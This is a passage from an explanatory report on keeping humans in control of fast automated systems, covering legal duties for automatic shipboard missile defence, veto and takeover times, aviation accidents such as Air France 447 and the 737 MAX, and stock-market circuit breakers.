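A crew defending its ship has the same duties, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". Mistaking an airliner for a missile raises questions of distinction and precaution. Proportionality matters if the missile is real but an airliner is close enough for the interceptor or debris to hit it.

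The word "feasible" makes the duty depend on the time available, so a crew with four minutes must check more than a crew with 15 seconds. Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the states drafting the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly because they thought it unrealistic. An honest mistake after reasonable checks is therefore not a breach.

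States differ on how sure the attacker must be. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", while the United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out "mere speculation". These standards can conflict with the expected-loss calculation, which favoured automatic fire at any track with more than a 27 percent chance of being a missile when both errors were equally bad. For example, a Norwegian captain could not lawfully fire at a track with a 40 percent chance of being a missile. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake and the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the harm a misidentification would do, which is close to the reasoning behind the calculation.

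### When must the captain verify the target?

Because automatic fire can cover objects that the radar has not yet detected, the captain may have nothing specific to check when activating it.

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, concludes that nobody can finish verifying the target at activation. The Protocol tells attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean the particular objects they will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't tell anyone whether the object on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four tasks. On an Aegis ship, they would fall roughly as follows:

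| Task | Semi-Auto | Auto-Special |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information about the track | Radar, IFF and sailors | Mostly radar and IFF |
| Judge whether the information is reliable | The crew | The computer, as far as its programming allows |
| Decide what kinds of object are lawful targets | The captain and crew | The captain, when approving the rule |
| Confirm that this track is one of them | The crew | The computer, unless somebody stops it |

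The same problem affects proportionality, because nobody can estimate the civilian harm from a shot without knowing where the target is and what is near it. Sari describes three ways to deal with this after activation. The system can send its information back to a person, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, although almost all experts consider proportionality too hard for current machines. Or it can hold fire whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes it much less useful as a weapon.

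The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants the commander to make these judgements beforehand. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats every strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the system. The commander must therefore judge all the strikes the system might make, over the whole area and period of its use, and allow for foreseeable changes. Some rules on mines set a precedent, because they apply from the moment a soldier lays one.

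The ICRC thinks a commander can make such a judgement only under strict limits, including restricting targets to those that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. An enemy missile remains a lawful target however long the automatic mode is on, but a lorry that carries soldiers in the morning may carry fleeing civilians in the afternoon.

Sari objects that the ICRC also reserves legal assessments for humans. If confirming the target is a legal assessment, and nobody can do it until the target appears, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC doesn't believe that, so Sari drops the requirement that a human must confirm the target. In Sari's view, people must check the target if this is feasible and they can do it better than the machine. But if their checking would make the defence fail, a reliable enough machine may do all of the verification.

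Sari's view therefore extends the duty beyond activation but may require less human involvement. The two views differ little when a firing rule matches almost nothing except real missiles, because a judgement about the whole class is then right for nearly every target. They differ more when the rule often matches other things. Before the 2003 war, a commander could have judged correctly that anti-radiation missiles were lawful targets, but that judgement would not have verified anything about the Tornado that Patriot mistook for one.

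### Automatic fire beside an air route

Suppose the captain activates the hypothetical cruise missile rule for ten minutes. The rule covers tracks below 1,000 feet within 20 nautical miles of the ship. Airliners are passing ten nautical miles away at 30,000 feet.

Under the ICRC's approach, the captain must ask beforehand what else could match the rule. The airliners could not match it, even with broken transponders, because they are far too high. The looser rule for drones applies at altitudes up to 5,000 feet and speeds of 300 knots or more. An airliner with a broken transponder might match it during an emergency descent towards the ship. The captain can foresee this, and so should tighten the rule or leave such tracks to the crew.

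Under Sari's approach, the captain needs the same preparation, but a track that appears in the sixth minute must still be confirmed as a missile. If it is a single track and the crew has about a minute, a sailor can check its height and course, and therefore should. If several supersonic missiles leave only 15 seconds, human checks may not be feasible, and the crew may have to rely on the computer's checks.

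Suppose the crew learns in the eighth minute that the ship's IFF has failed. The ICRC would expect the captain to have allowed for foreseeable failures before activating the system. In Sari's view, the duty to verify still applies, and the computer can no longer properly do its share of the verification. The captain should then change the rule or return the firing decision to the crew.

The Protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A crew that recognises an airliner in time must therefore stop the shot, whichever view is right about activation. The safest reading for a captain is that the duties require a full judgement of the rule and its surroundings before activation, and whatever checks time allows before each shot.

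### Who answers for a wrong shot?

The draft text that states were discussing in Geneva in June 2026, which Sari quotes, says that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines".

Horowitz considers the commander who authorised the weapon's use accountable. On an Aegis ship that is normally the captain, who controls the activation of the rules. The legal test is whether the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time. An international appeals court applied such a test in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, when it asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that an object was serving a military purpose. A hidden IFF fault would help the captain's defence, but activating a loose rule under a busy air route would weaken it.

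An operator who did not use the veto may also be responsible. The British military manual applies the duty of precaution to everyone from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. An operator with a working abort button arguably has that discretion, but only if there is time to see the mistake. The Army board that recommended a reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown thought there had been enough evidence to stop the attack. A force can discipline people for poor judgement without showing that they broke the laws of war.

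Designers are harder to hold responsible. The Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which hardly describes an engineer who wrote Patriot's identification criteria years before the war. The directive requires Pentagon officials to test and review weapons, and the Geneva draft says that responsibility should be considered across a weapon's whole life. Neither makes clear who would answer for criteria that were too loose. Aegis crews do part of the designer's job by writing the rules, so a captain who approved a bad rule would find it harder to blame the manufacturer.

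### Where the international talks stand

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In November 2026 they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

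Supervised defensive modes would probably remain legal under most of the proposals. The June draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. It excludes systems for which people choose the specific target or group of targets, so it would not cover semi-automatic fire. It would probably cover automatic fire at future tracks, but it permits such weapons if their users obey the existing laws of war. Some delegations wanted a narrow definition so that new rules would not cover weapons they already consider lawful.

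The ICRC asked the experts to add a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would still allow a ship to fire automatically at missiles. It also proposed confining these weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. For a ship beside an air route, the effect of that proposal depends on how much airspace counts as part of the situation. If all the airspace above the ship counts, the captain could not switch on automatic fire even under heavy attack. If only the zone below 1,000 feet that the firing rule covers counts, airliners at 30,000 feet would not prevent the captain from switching it on.

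## Can people take control back once the machine is acting?

A crew can take control back only if it notices a mistake, understands it and acts before the harm is done. An incoming missile may leave about ten seconds to do all three. In one experiment, people needed 7 to 12 seconds just to work out where the cars around them were. In three airliner crashes, pilots had their hands on the controls and still failed to recover.

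### Four ways to intervene

On the captain's ship, a sailor can turn the firing key to red, change the mode or destroy a missile in flight. A higher command can also withdraw the ship's authority to fire.

| Action | What it stops | What it does not stop | What it leaves undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the next shot | All further launches | Missiles already in flight | The whole ship, until someone turns the key back |
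| Change to semi-automatic mode | Launches that nobody has ordered | Missiles already in flight | The ship, against any attack too fast or too large for the crew |
| Abort in flight | One missile | Another shot at the same track | Nothing, if the target was harmless |
| Withdraw authority | All shots without permission from above | Missiles already in flight | Everyone the weapon protects, if permission takes longer than the attack |

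If the ship has already fired a missile at an airliner, only aborting the missile can save the passengers. But the airliner still meets the firing rule, so the ship may fire at it again. So the crew has to abort the missile and also either block the next shot, change the mode or correct the rule.

Any real missiles among the tracks keep getting closer while the next shot is blocked. If a crew spends ten seconds checking one track with the key at red, the subsonic missile in the earlier calculation comes 2.9 km closer and the supersonic one 10 km.

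Withdrawing authority is the bluntest of the four, and in 2003 it in effect took the Patriot batteries out of the fight.

### The veto window

The veto window runs from the first sign of a mistake to the last moment when a person can still prevent the harm. A veto works only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) ≤ *W*

where *W* is the length of the window.

Suppose an interceptor flies for 15 seconds, and the crew must abort it at least 2 seconds before impact. If the launch is the first sign of trouble, the crew has 13 seconds to stop it. They take 4 seconds to notice which track the ship has fired at, 8 to work out that it is an airliner, and 3 to pass the order to the sailor with the abort button. That adds up to 15 seconds, so the sailor presses the button 2 seconds too late.

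| Change | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 s | 8 s | 3 s | 15 s | 2 seconds too late |
| A display that shows height and climb beside the track | 4 s | 5 s | 3 s | 12 s | 1 second to spare |
| An abort button for whoever sees the mistake | 4 s | 8 s | 1 s | 13 s | Just in time |
| Both | 4 s | 5 s | 1 s | 10 s | 3 seconds to spare |

These times are invented, and each real crew's times would vary. If the crew with the better display has normally distributed times with an average of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 3, it will still be too late 37 percent of the time. To succeed 19 times in 20, it would have to average about 8 seconds. The direct button also has a drawback, because a sailor who can abort without asking can abort a good shot at a real missile.

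Engineers could give crews more time to intervene by making the system announce each shot before it fires. With a five-second countdown, this crew would have 18 seconds. The countdown would take up little of the 63 seconds available before launch against the subsonic missile in the earlier calculation, but a third of the 15 seconds available against the supersonic one.

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano similarly require every anomaly to produce a signal early enough for a person to respond before the consequences. The requirement is sound but hard to meet when the launch is the first anomaly. The missiles that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 reportedly took less than ten seconds to reach his jet. The same 2-second cut-off would leave a window of under 8 seconds, too short even for the invented crew with both improvements.

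### How quickly drivers take over

After the Patriot shootdowns, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to make operators alert at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley interpreted the panic as the crew's scramble to get back into the loop. Researchers have studied that scramble closely in cars, where a driver must take over when the automation reaches its limits.

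*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies, nearly all of which used driving simulators, measured how long people took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a hazard. Average times for the experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. The standard deviation understates the differences between individual drivers because it measures variation between condition averages.

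Some of this spread comes from how much time people think they have. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so with no time pressure. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and more variable than those who had been monitoring the car.

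Practice, handheld devices and the type of warning also affect how quickly people take over. In Zhang and colleagues' data, people were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 1.3 seconds slower if they were holding a device such as a phone. In a few studies, people took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the warning used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. But people can ignore warnings. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues.

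### Why reaction time is misleading

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is on the road. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* therefore splits the takeover into two parts, using 540 simulated or recorded samples.

 

Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. Bringing the car under control took another 3.89 seconds on average and varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.81 seconds. The slowest driver took more than 21 seconds.

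In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding directly. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a view from above and marked which were faster or slower than their own. They stopped getting better at placing the cars once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but were still getting better at judging speeds at 20 seconds. This is a concern for air defence, where speed helps to distinguish a missile from an airliner, although a radar display can show the speed as a number.

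Regaining steady control takes longer still. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reported that 37 drivers in a motorway simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which a car was closing on the one ahead. In 78.5 percent of them, the cars came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the automation disengaged than in the five seconds before. This shows that danger can keep growing after a person takes over, but not that the drivers made things worse, because people tend to step in when a situation is already deteriorating.

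Designers who plan around the average takeover time will fail many drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. It also warns against asking too early, since drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. Some cars ask too late. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over about half a second before leaving their lane.

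A trained crew watching its consoles should do better than a driver reading a newspaper. But most of these drivers were clearly asked to take over, while a crew supervising automatic fire has to notice for itself that something is wrong. If the crew needs 7 to 12 seconds to understand the situation, that takes up most or all of the 13 seconds available for a veto. A calculation that allows only 2.72 seconds would therefore overstate the time left to act.

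### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. All 228 people aboard died. The timings come from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigation authority.

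| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and starts to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

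In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, so the pilot has to lower the nose. The copilot kept raising it. The aircraft had needed little or no nose-up input, because its remaining flight controls would have held it roughly level.

BEA thought that after about two minutes only an exceptionally purposeful crew could perhaps have recovered, so the crew had roughly that long to act, far longer than any missile would allow. The copilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected and reacted within seconds, but they failed to understand the situation. The aircraft's messages gave them little help. They reported the disconnection and the loss of some protections, but none identified the faulty speed measurements as the cause.

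The stall warning made matters worse. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds had become so low that the computers rejected them as invalid. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted.

Training had not prepared the copilots for this. They had practised approaches to a stall at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The captain came in halfway through and would have had to question them to find out what had happened, but there was no time.

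### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, by contrast, the automation did not give up control to the pilots. A function called MCAS could tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the air. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS could move the tail for almost ten seconds at a time. The captain could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after he released the switch. He did not know the system existed, but he successfully countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing all 189 people aboard. To stop MCAS from moving the tail again, the captain needed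 to use the two switches that cut power to the tail's motor. A different crew had used them the day before and landed the same aircraft safely.

Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, criticised the assumption in 2019 because Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement alone, without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

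Before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines which switches cut power to the motor that MCAS used to move the tail. The crew used them about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. But the nose was already heavy and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the air pressed too hard on the tail for the pilots to move it back with the hand wheel. Power to the motor later came back on, apparently because the crew wanted to use it to raise the nose. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people aboard.

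The Ethiopian crew identified the right remedy and applied it, which makes theirs the more troubling case for anyone who relies on a veto. Cutting off the machine stopped its next action but did not undo the effects of its earlier ones. A missile crew has the same problem when it turns the firing key to red with interceptors already in the air.

Boeing's redesign limits what MCAS can do rather than relying on pilots to react faster. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. These limits reduce the harm MCAS can do before a pilot overrides it.

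### A machine that takes over and gives control back

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter shows that a machine can take control at the last moment and return it safely. The US Air Force began using it in 2014. The computer continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it is about to be too late to pull up and clear the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, climbs and hands control back. Pilots can override it.

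By July 2019 the system had saved eight pilots in seven incidents, according to the F-35 programme, which was then adopting it. In 2016, a trainee passed out during a hard turn and his jet dived towards the Arizona desert while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the jet out as he was coming round. A count of rescues leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, but it is hard to argue that the system made no difference in a case like this one.

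The engineers designed the automatic pull-up system to act so late that a pilot who was awake and paying attention would normally have pulled up already. It therefore seldom interferes with deliberate low flying, and pilots have less reason to switch it off. Pilots don't ordinarily need time to veto it, because when it acts they have almost run out of time to save the aircraft themselves.

Identifying targets is much harder than avoiding the ground. The F-16's computer can measure the aircraft's speed and position, the ground is fixed and undisguised, and climbing is nearly always the right response. An air defence computer has to infer what a distant object is, possibly while an enemy is trying to deceive it, and its false alarms do far more harm than an unnecessary climb. The F-16 pilot also regains control of a climbing aircraft with working instruments, whereas the Air France copilots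 regained control without reliable speed readings.

The F-16's record is therefore good evidence for last-second automation where the danger is easy to measure and the remedy is nearly harmless. It would support automatic fire only against targets that the machine can recognise almost as reliably as it recognises the ground.

### Returning to automatic mode

Suppose the captain's ship loses its IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment during an attack, and the captain takes the ship out of automatic mode. A minute later the equipment seems to work again. Somebody has to decide whether to switch back, or whether the system may do so by itself.

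In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose permissions immediately when the evidence it relies on fails, and regain them slowly. His example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. If jamming interrupts its navigation, one clean position update should not restore its permission to attack. He wants the evidence to stay good for some time, be independently confirmed, or be backed by a new human order first. The permission should also lapse if the target track or the software changes before the weapon fires.

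An enemy could exploit a weapon that returns to automatic mode too easily after jamming. If a jammer repeatedly transmits for eight seconds and pauses for two, a weapon that returns to automatic mode at the first clean signal is allowed to fire a fifth of the time, at moments the enemy chooses. Requiring ten clean seconds in a row would prevent this, but the same cheap jammer would then keep the weapon out of automatic mode indefinitely.

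Oktenli proposes removing only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence. A ship without IFF might still fire automatically at objects flying so low and fast that they can only be missiles, and leave aircraft to the crew. He accepts that a short-range defence under saturation attack needs a different recovery rule from a drone searching for targets near civilians. The proposal is persuasive as engineering, but he offers no trial results, and finding the right delay for each weapon would require tests against a determined jammer.

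The Air France crash gives some support to his warning about automatic recovery. The autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button, but the flight directors, bars on the display that guide the pilot's inputs, disappeared and reappeared several times on their own. The BEA thought their return made them more credible and may have influenced how the copilot reacted to the stall warning.

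Patriot's second shootdown was also an unintended return to automatic fire, if Hawley's account of the order to ready the launchers is right. That mistake would be harder to make with a separate command that is labeled "resume automatic fire" and shows which tracks the system will attack immediately.

### Authority that expires

A captain can also approve automatic fire for a fixed period, after which the ship returns to semi-automatic mode unless someone renews the approval. Automatic fire then ends without anybody having to notice a problem. If the mode were open-ended and everybody forgot about it, it would stay on through the lull after an attack, when airliners may return to the area.

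Merat and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports the idea that people take over better when they expect to. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off when drivers had looked away from the road for ten seconds. From about ten seconds after taking over, drivers steered more steadily if the switch-off had come on schedule. The researchers doubted, however, that regular switch-offs were a practical way to keep drivers attentive.

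The approval could run out in the middle of an attack. If an approval lasts ten minutes and an attack lasts two, an attack that begins at a random moment has a 20 percent chance of being interrupted by an expiry. The captain can reduce that risk by renewing early when new tracks appear, and a warning one minute before the expiry would help. But a crew that renews every ten minutes for weeks may start to press the button without thinking, and the expiry would then no longer be a safeguard.

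Software could instead extend the approval for as long as missiles are approaching. That would prevent a lapse during a real attack, but false missile tracks could then keep the automatic mode on when it is most dangerous, and Patriot crews saw hundreds of them in 2003. It would be safer for the system to prompt a person to approve or refuse an extension, and to keep the existing approval in force for the few seconds the person needs to decide.

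## What do stock market circuit breakers show about stopping fast automation?

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. Exchanges have used circuit breakers since the late 1980s, so there is far more evidence about them than about halting automatic weapons. They seem to limit the damage from a crash, but they depend on an authority that can stop everyone at once, and no such authority exists over two enemies. Knight Capital, a trading firm that could not stop its own program, is a closer parallel to a weapons crew.

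### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in less than five minutes, with no news to explain the drop, and recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. The timeline here follows that report as described in a trade-press article, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and quoted at length in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

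The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors were already worried about European government debt, and by early afternoon the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from about $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 pm a fund company, which press reports named as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

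The company set a program to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule was weak because heavy trading doesn't always mean there are many buyers. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 1,800. If they then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400, although no new buyers had appeared. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once made a sale of at least this size over five hours, partly by hand.

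| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. The first buyers include high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated. The E-mini falls by about 3 percent, and the program sells faster as volume rises |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent |
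| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are down to $58 million, about 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise |
| 2:51 | The program finishes, having sold into the rising market |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares have largely recovered |

The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Some firms' trading programs shut down automatically because prices had moved so far. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Several firms stopped buying altogether, and those that switched to manual trading could handle only a few shares.

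With hardly any buyers left, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent away from the stock's 2:40 price, but investors who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), the exchange that ran the E-mini market, objected to the focus on the fund company's sale. It pointed out that the sale made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The company had also sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

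These figures fit the regulators' account, because much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing contracts to each other. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net, including the program's 35,000, while longer-term buyers took about 50,000. Without the program, net sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than the buyers took. This comparison is simplified, since everyone would have behaved differently if prices had not been falling, but it makes the sale look much more important than the 1.3 percent figure does. CME also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

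High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared these traders' activity on 6 May with the three previous days and found that the pattern did not change when prices fell. The fast traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The fast traders apparently kept trading as usual, which was little help because the market needed somebody to buy and hold. The regulators drew on an early version of this study, so the two accounts are not independent.

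In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near London's Heathrow airport, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016)). A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

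Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined both orders and completed trades, millisecond by millisecond, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His orders were too far from the current price to have much effect on later prices. His program was also reportedly off during the steepest fall. His guilty plea is evidence that he manipulated the market, but it doesn't establish how much he contributed to the crash.

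The same study gives reason to doubt the regulators' and CME's view that the five-second pause caused the recovery. As prices fell, reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the point at which the data system began to label the reports as late. Traders may have returned partly because they could again tell old prices from current ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have helped clear up the data problem. The pause is a plausible cause of the recovery, but a single crash isn't enough to prove it.

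### How the breakers work

The E-mini was paused by a CME rule called stop logic. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computer checks whether a chain of these orders would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or roughly half a percent. If so, the computer blocks all trades for five seconds. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction.

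Market-wide circuit breakers were introduced after the 1987 crash. A fall in the S&P 500 of 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close now pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. If the index closed at 6,000, the next day's limits would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

In 2010 the first limit was a 10 percent fall in another index, the Dow Jones. The Dow fell 9.2 percent at its worst during the flash crash, so the breaker did not halt trading. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) reports a consensus after the crash that a halt would have been better, and regulators tightened the limits.

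Regulators also introduced circuit breakers for single shares. The first version halted trading for five minutes if a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2012 the SEC brought in price bands, which Scharre describes in *Army of None*. Each band surrounds the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

Suppose a share has averaged $40 and the band extends 5 percent either side, from $38 to $42. A large sell order arrives, and the best remaining buyer offers $37. The exchange blocks that trade. If somebody offers at least $38 within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, it stops for five minutes. Under this rule, a share cannot fall from $40 to one cent in three minutes, as Accenture's did.

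Because the band moves with the price, it can miss a slower decline. A share that loses 1 percent a minute stays only about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, yet it loses about a quarter of its value in half an hour. The market-wide breaker measures from a fixed point, so a decline like this would trigger it, but only if the whole market were falling.

### Do halts calm traders or frighten them?

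Critics of circuit breakers argue that traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6 percent, trading halts at 7 percent, and a trader needs cash today. Selling now looks safer, because after a halt the trader would have to wait 15 minutes and may then get a lower price. If enough traders do the same, their sales push the market down to the limit.

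After sharp market falls in 2015, China's exchanges introduced a circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5 percent move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day. Within four trading days, the market had hit both limits twice and lost more than 10 percent of its value. The authorities suspended the breaker on 8 January.

The design probably made the rush worse. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave traders unable to sell until the next day. The first two American limits are six points apart, and the second stops trading for only another 15 minutes. But the market had fallen sharply several times in 2015, before it had this breaker, so some of the loss might have happened anyway.

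The American market-wide circuit breaker had tripped only once, in October 1997, before the pandemic tripped it on four days in March 2020 (Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*). The halts did not reverse the falls. The S&P 500 closed 7.6 and 9.5 percent down on the first two of those days (Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020), which suggests that the halts may at least have slowed the falls.

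Researchers disagree about whether there was a magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7 percent limit. That fits the theory, but a panic can also speed up when no halt is near. The New York Stock Exchange reported that on three of the four days the market stayed close to 7 percent down after the halt, while on 16 March it fell almost twice as far. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The federation is a trade body whose members operate the breakers, so they have a stake in the answer.

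Evidence on what happens after a halt is also mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of the same four days, found that prices swung more when trading resumed and that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. But people bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest, so the pause seems to have brought buyers back. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* reports that academics generally consider breakers prudent but have little evidence that they reduce volatility afterwards.

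Single-share breakers trip far more often. An average day brings a handful of halts, but there were more than 1,200 on 24 August 2015 and about 816 on 16 March 2020. These counts show how often prices moved sharply, but they are weak evidence of whether each halt helped. Hundreds of halts can cause confusion, because traders can't easily value a fund when many of the shares it owns have stopped trading. Gregory Berman, an SEC official, told Scharre that breakers do not prevent the initial problem but stop its consequences from becoming catastrophic. The evidence fits his claim better than the idea that a pause restores calm.

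### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Circuit breakers, which protect a market from sudden price moves, don't necessarily protect a firm from its own software. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff could not stop a program that was trading by mistake.

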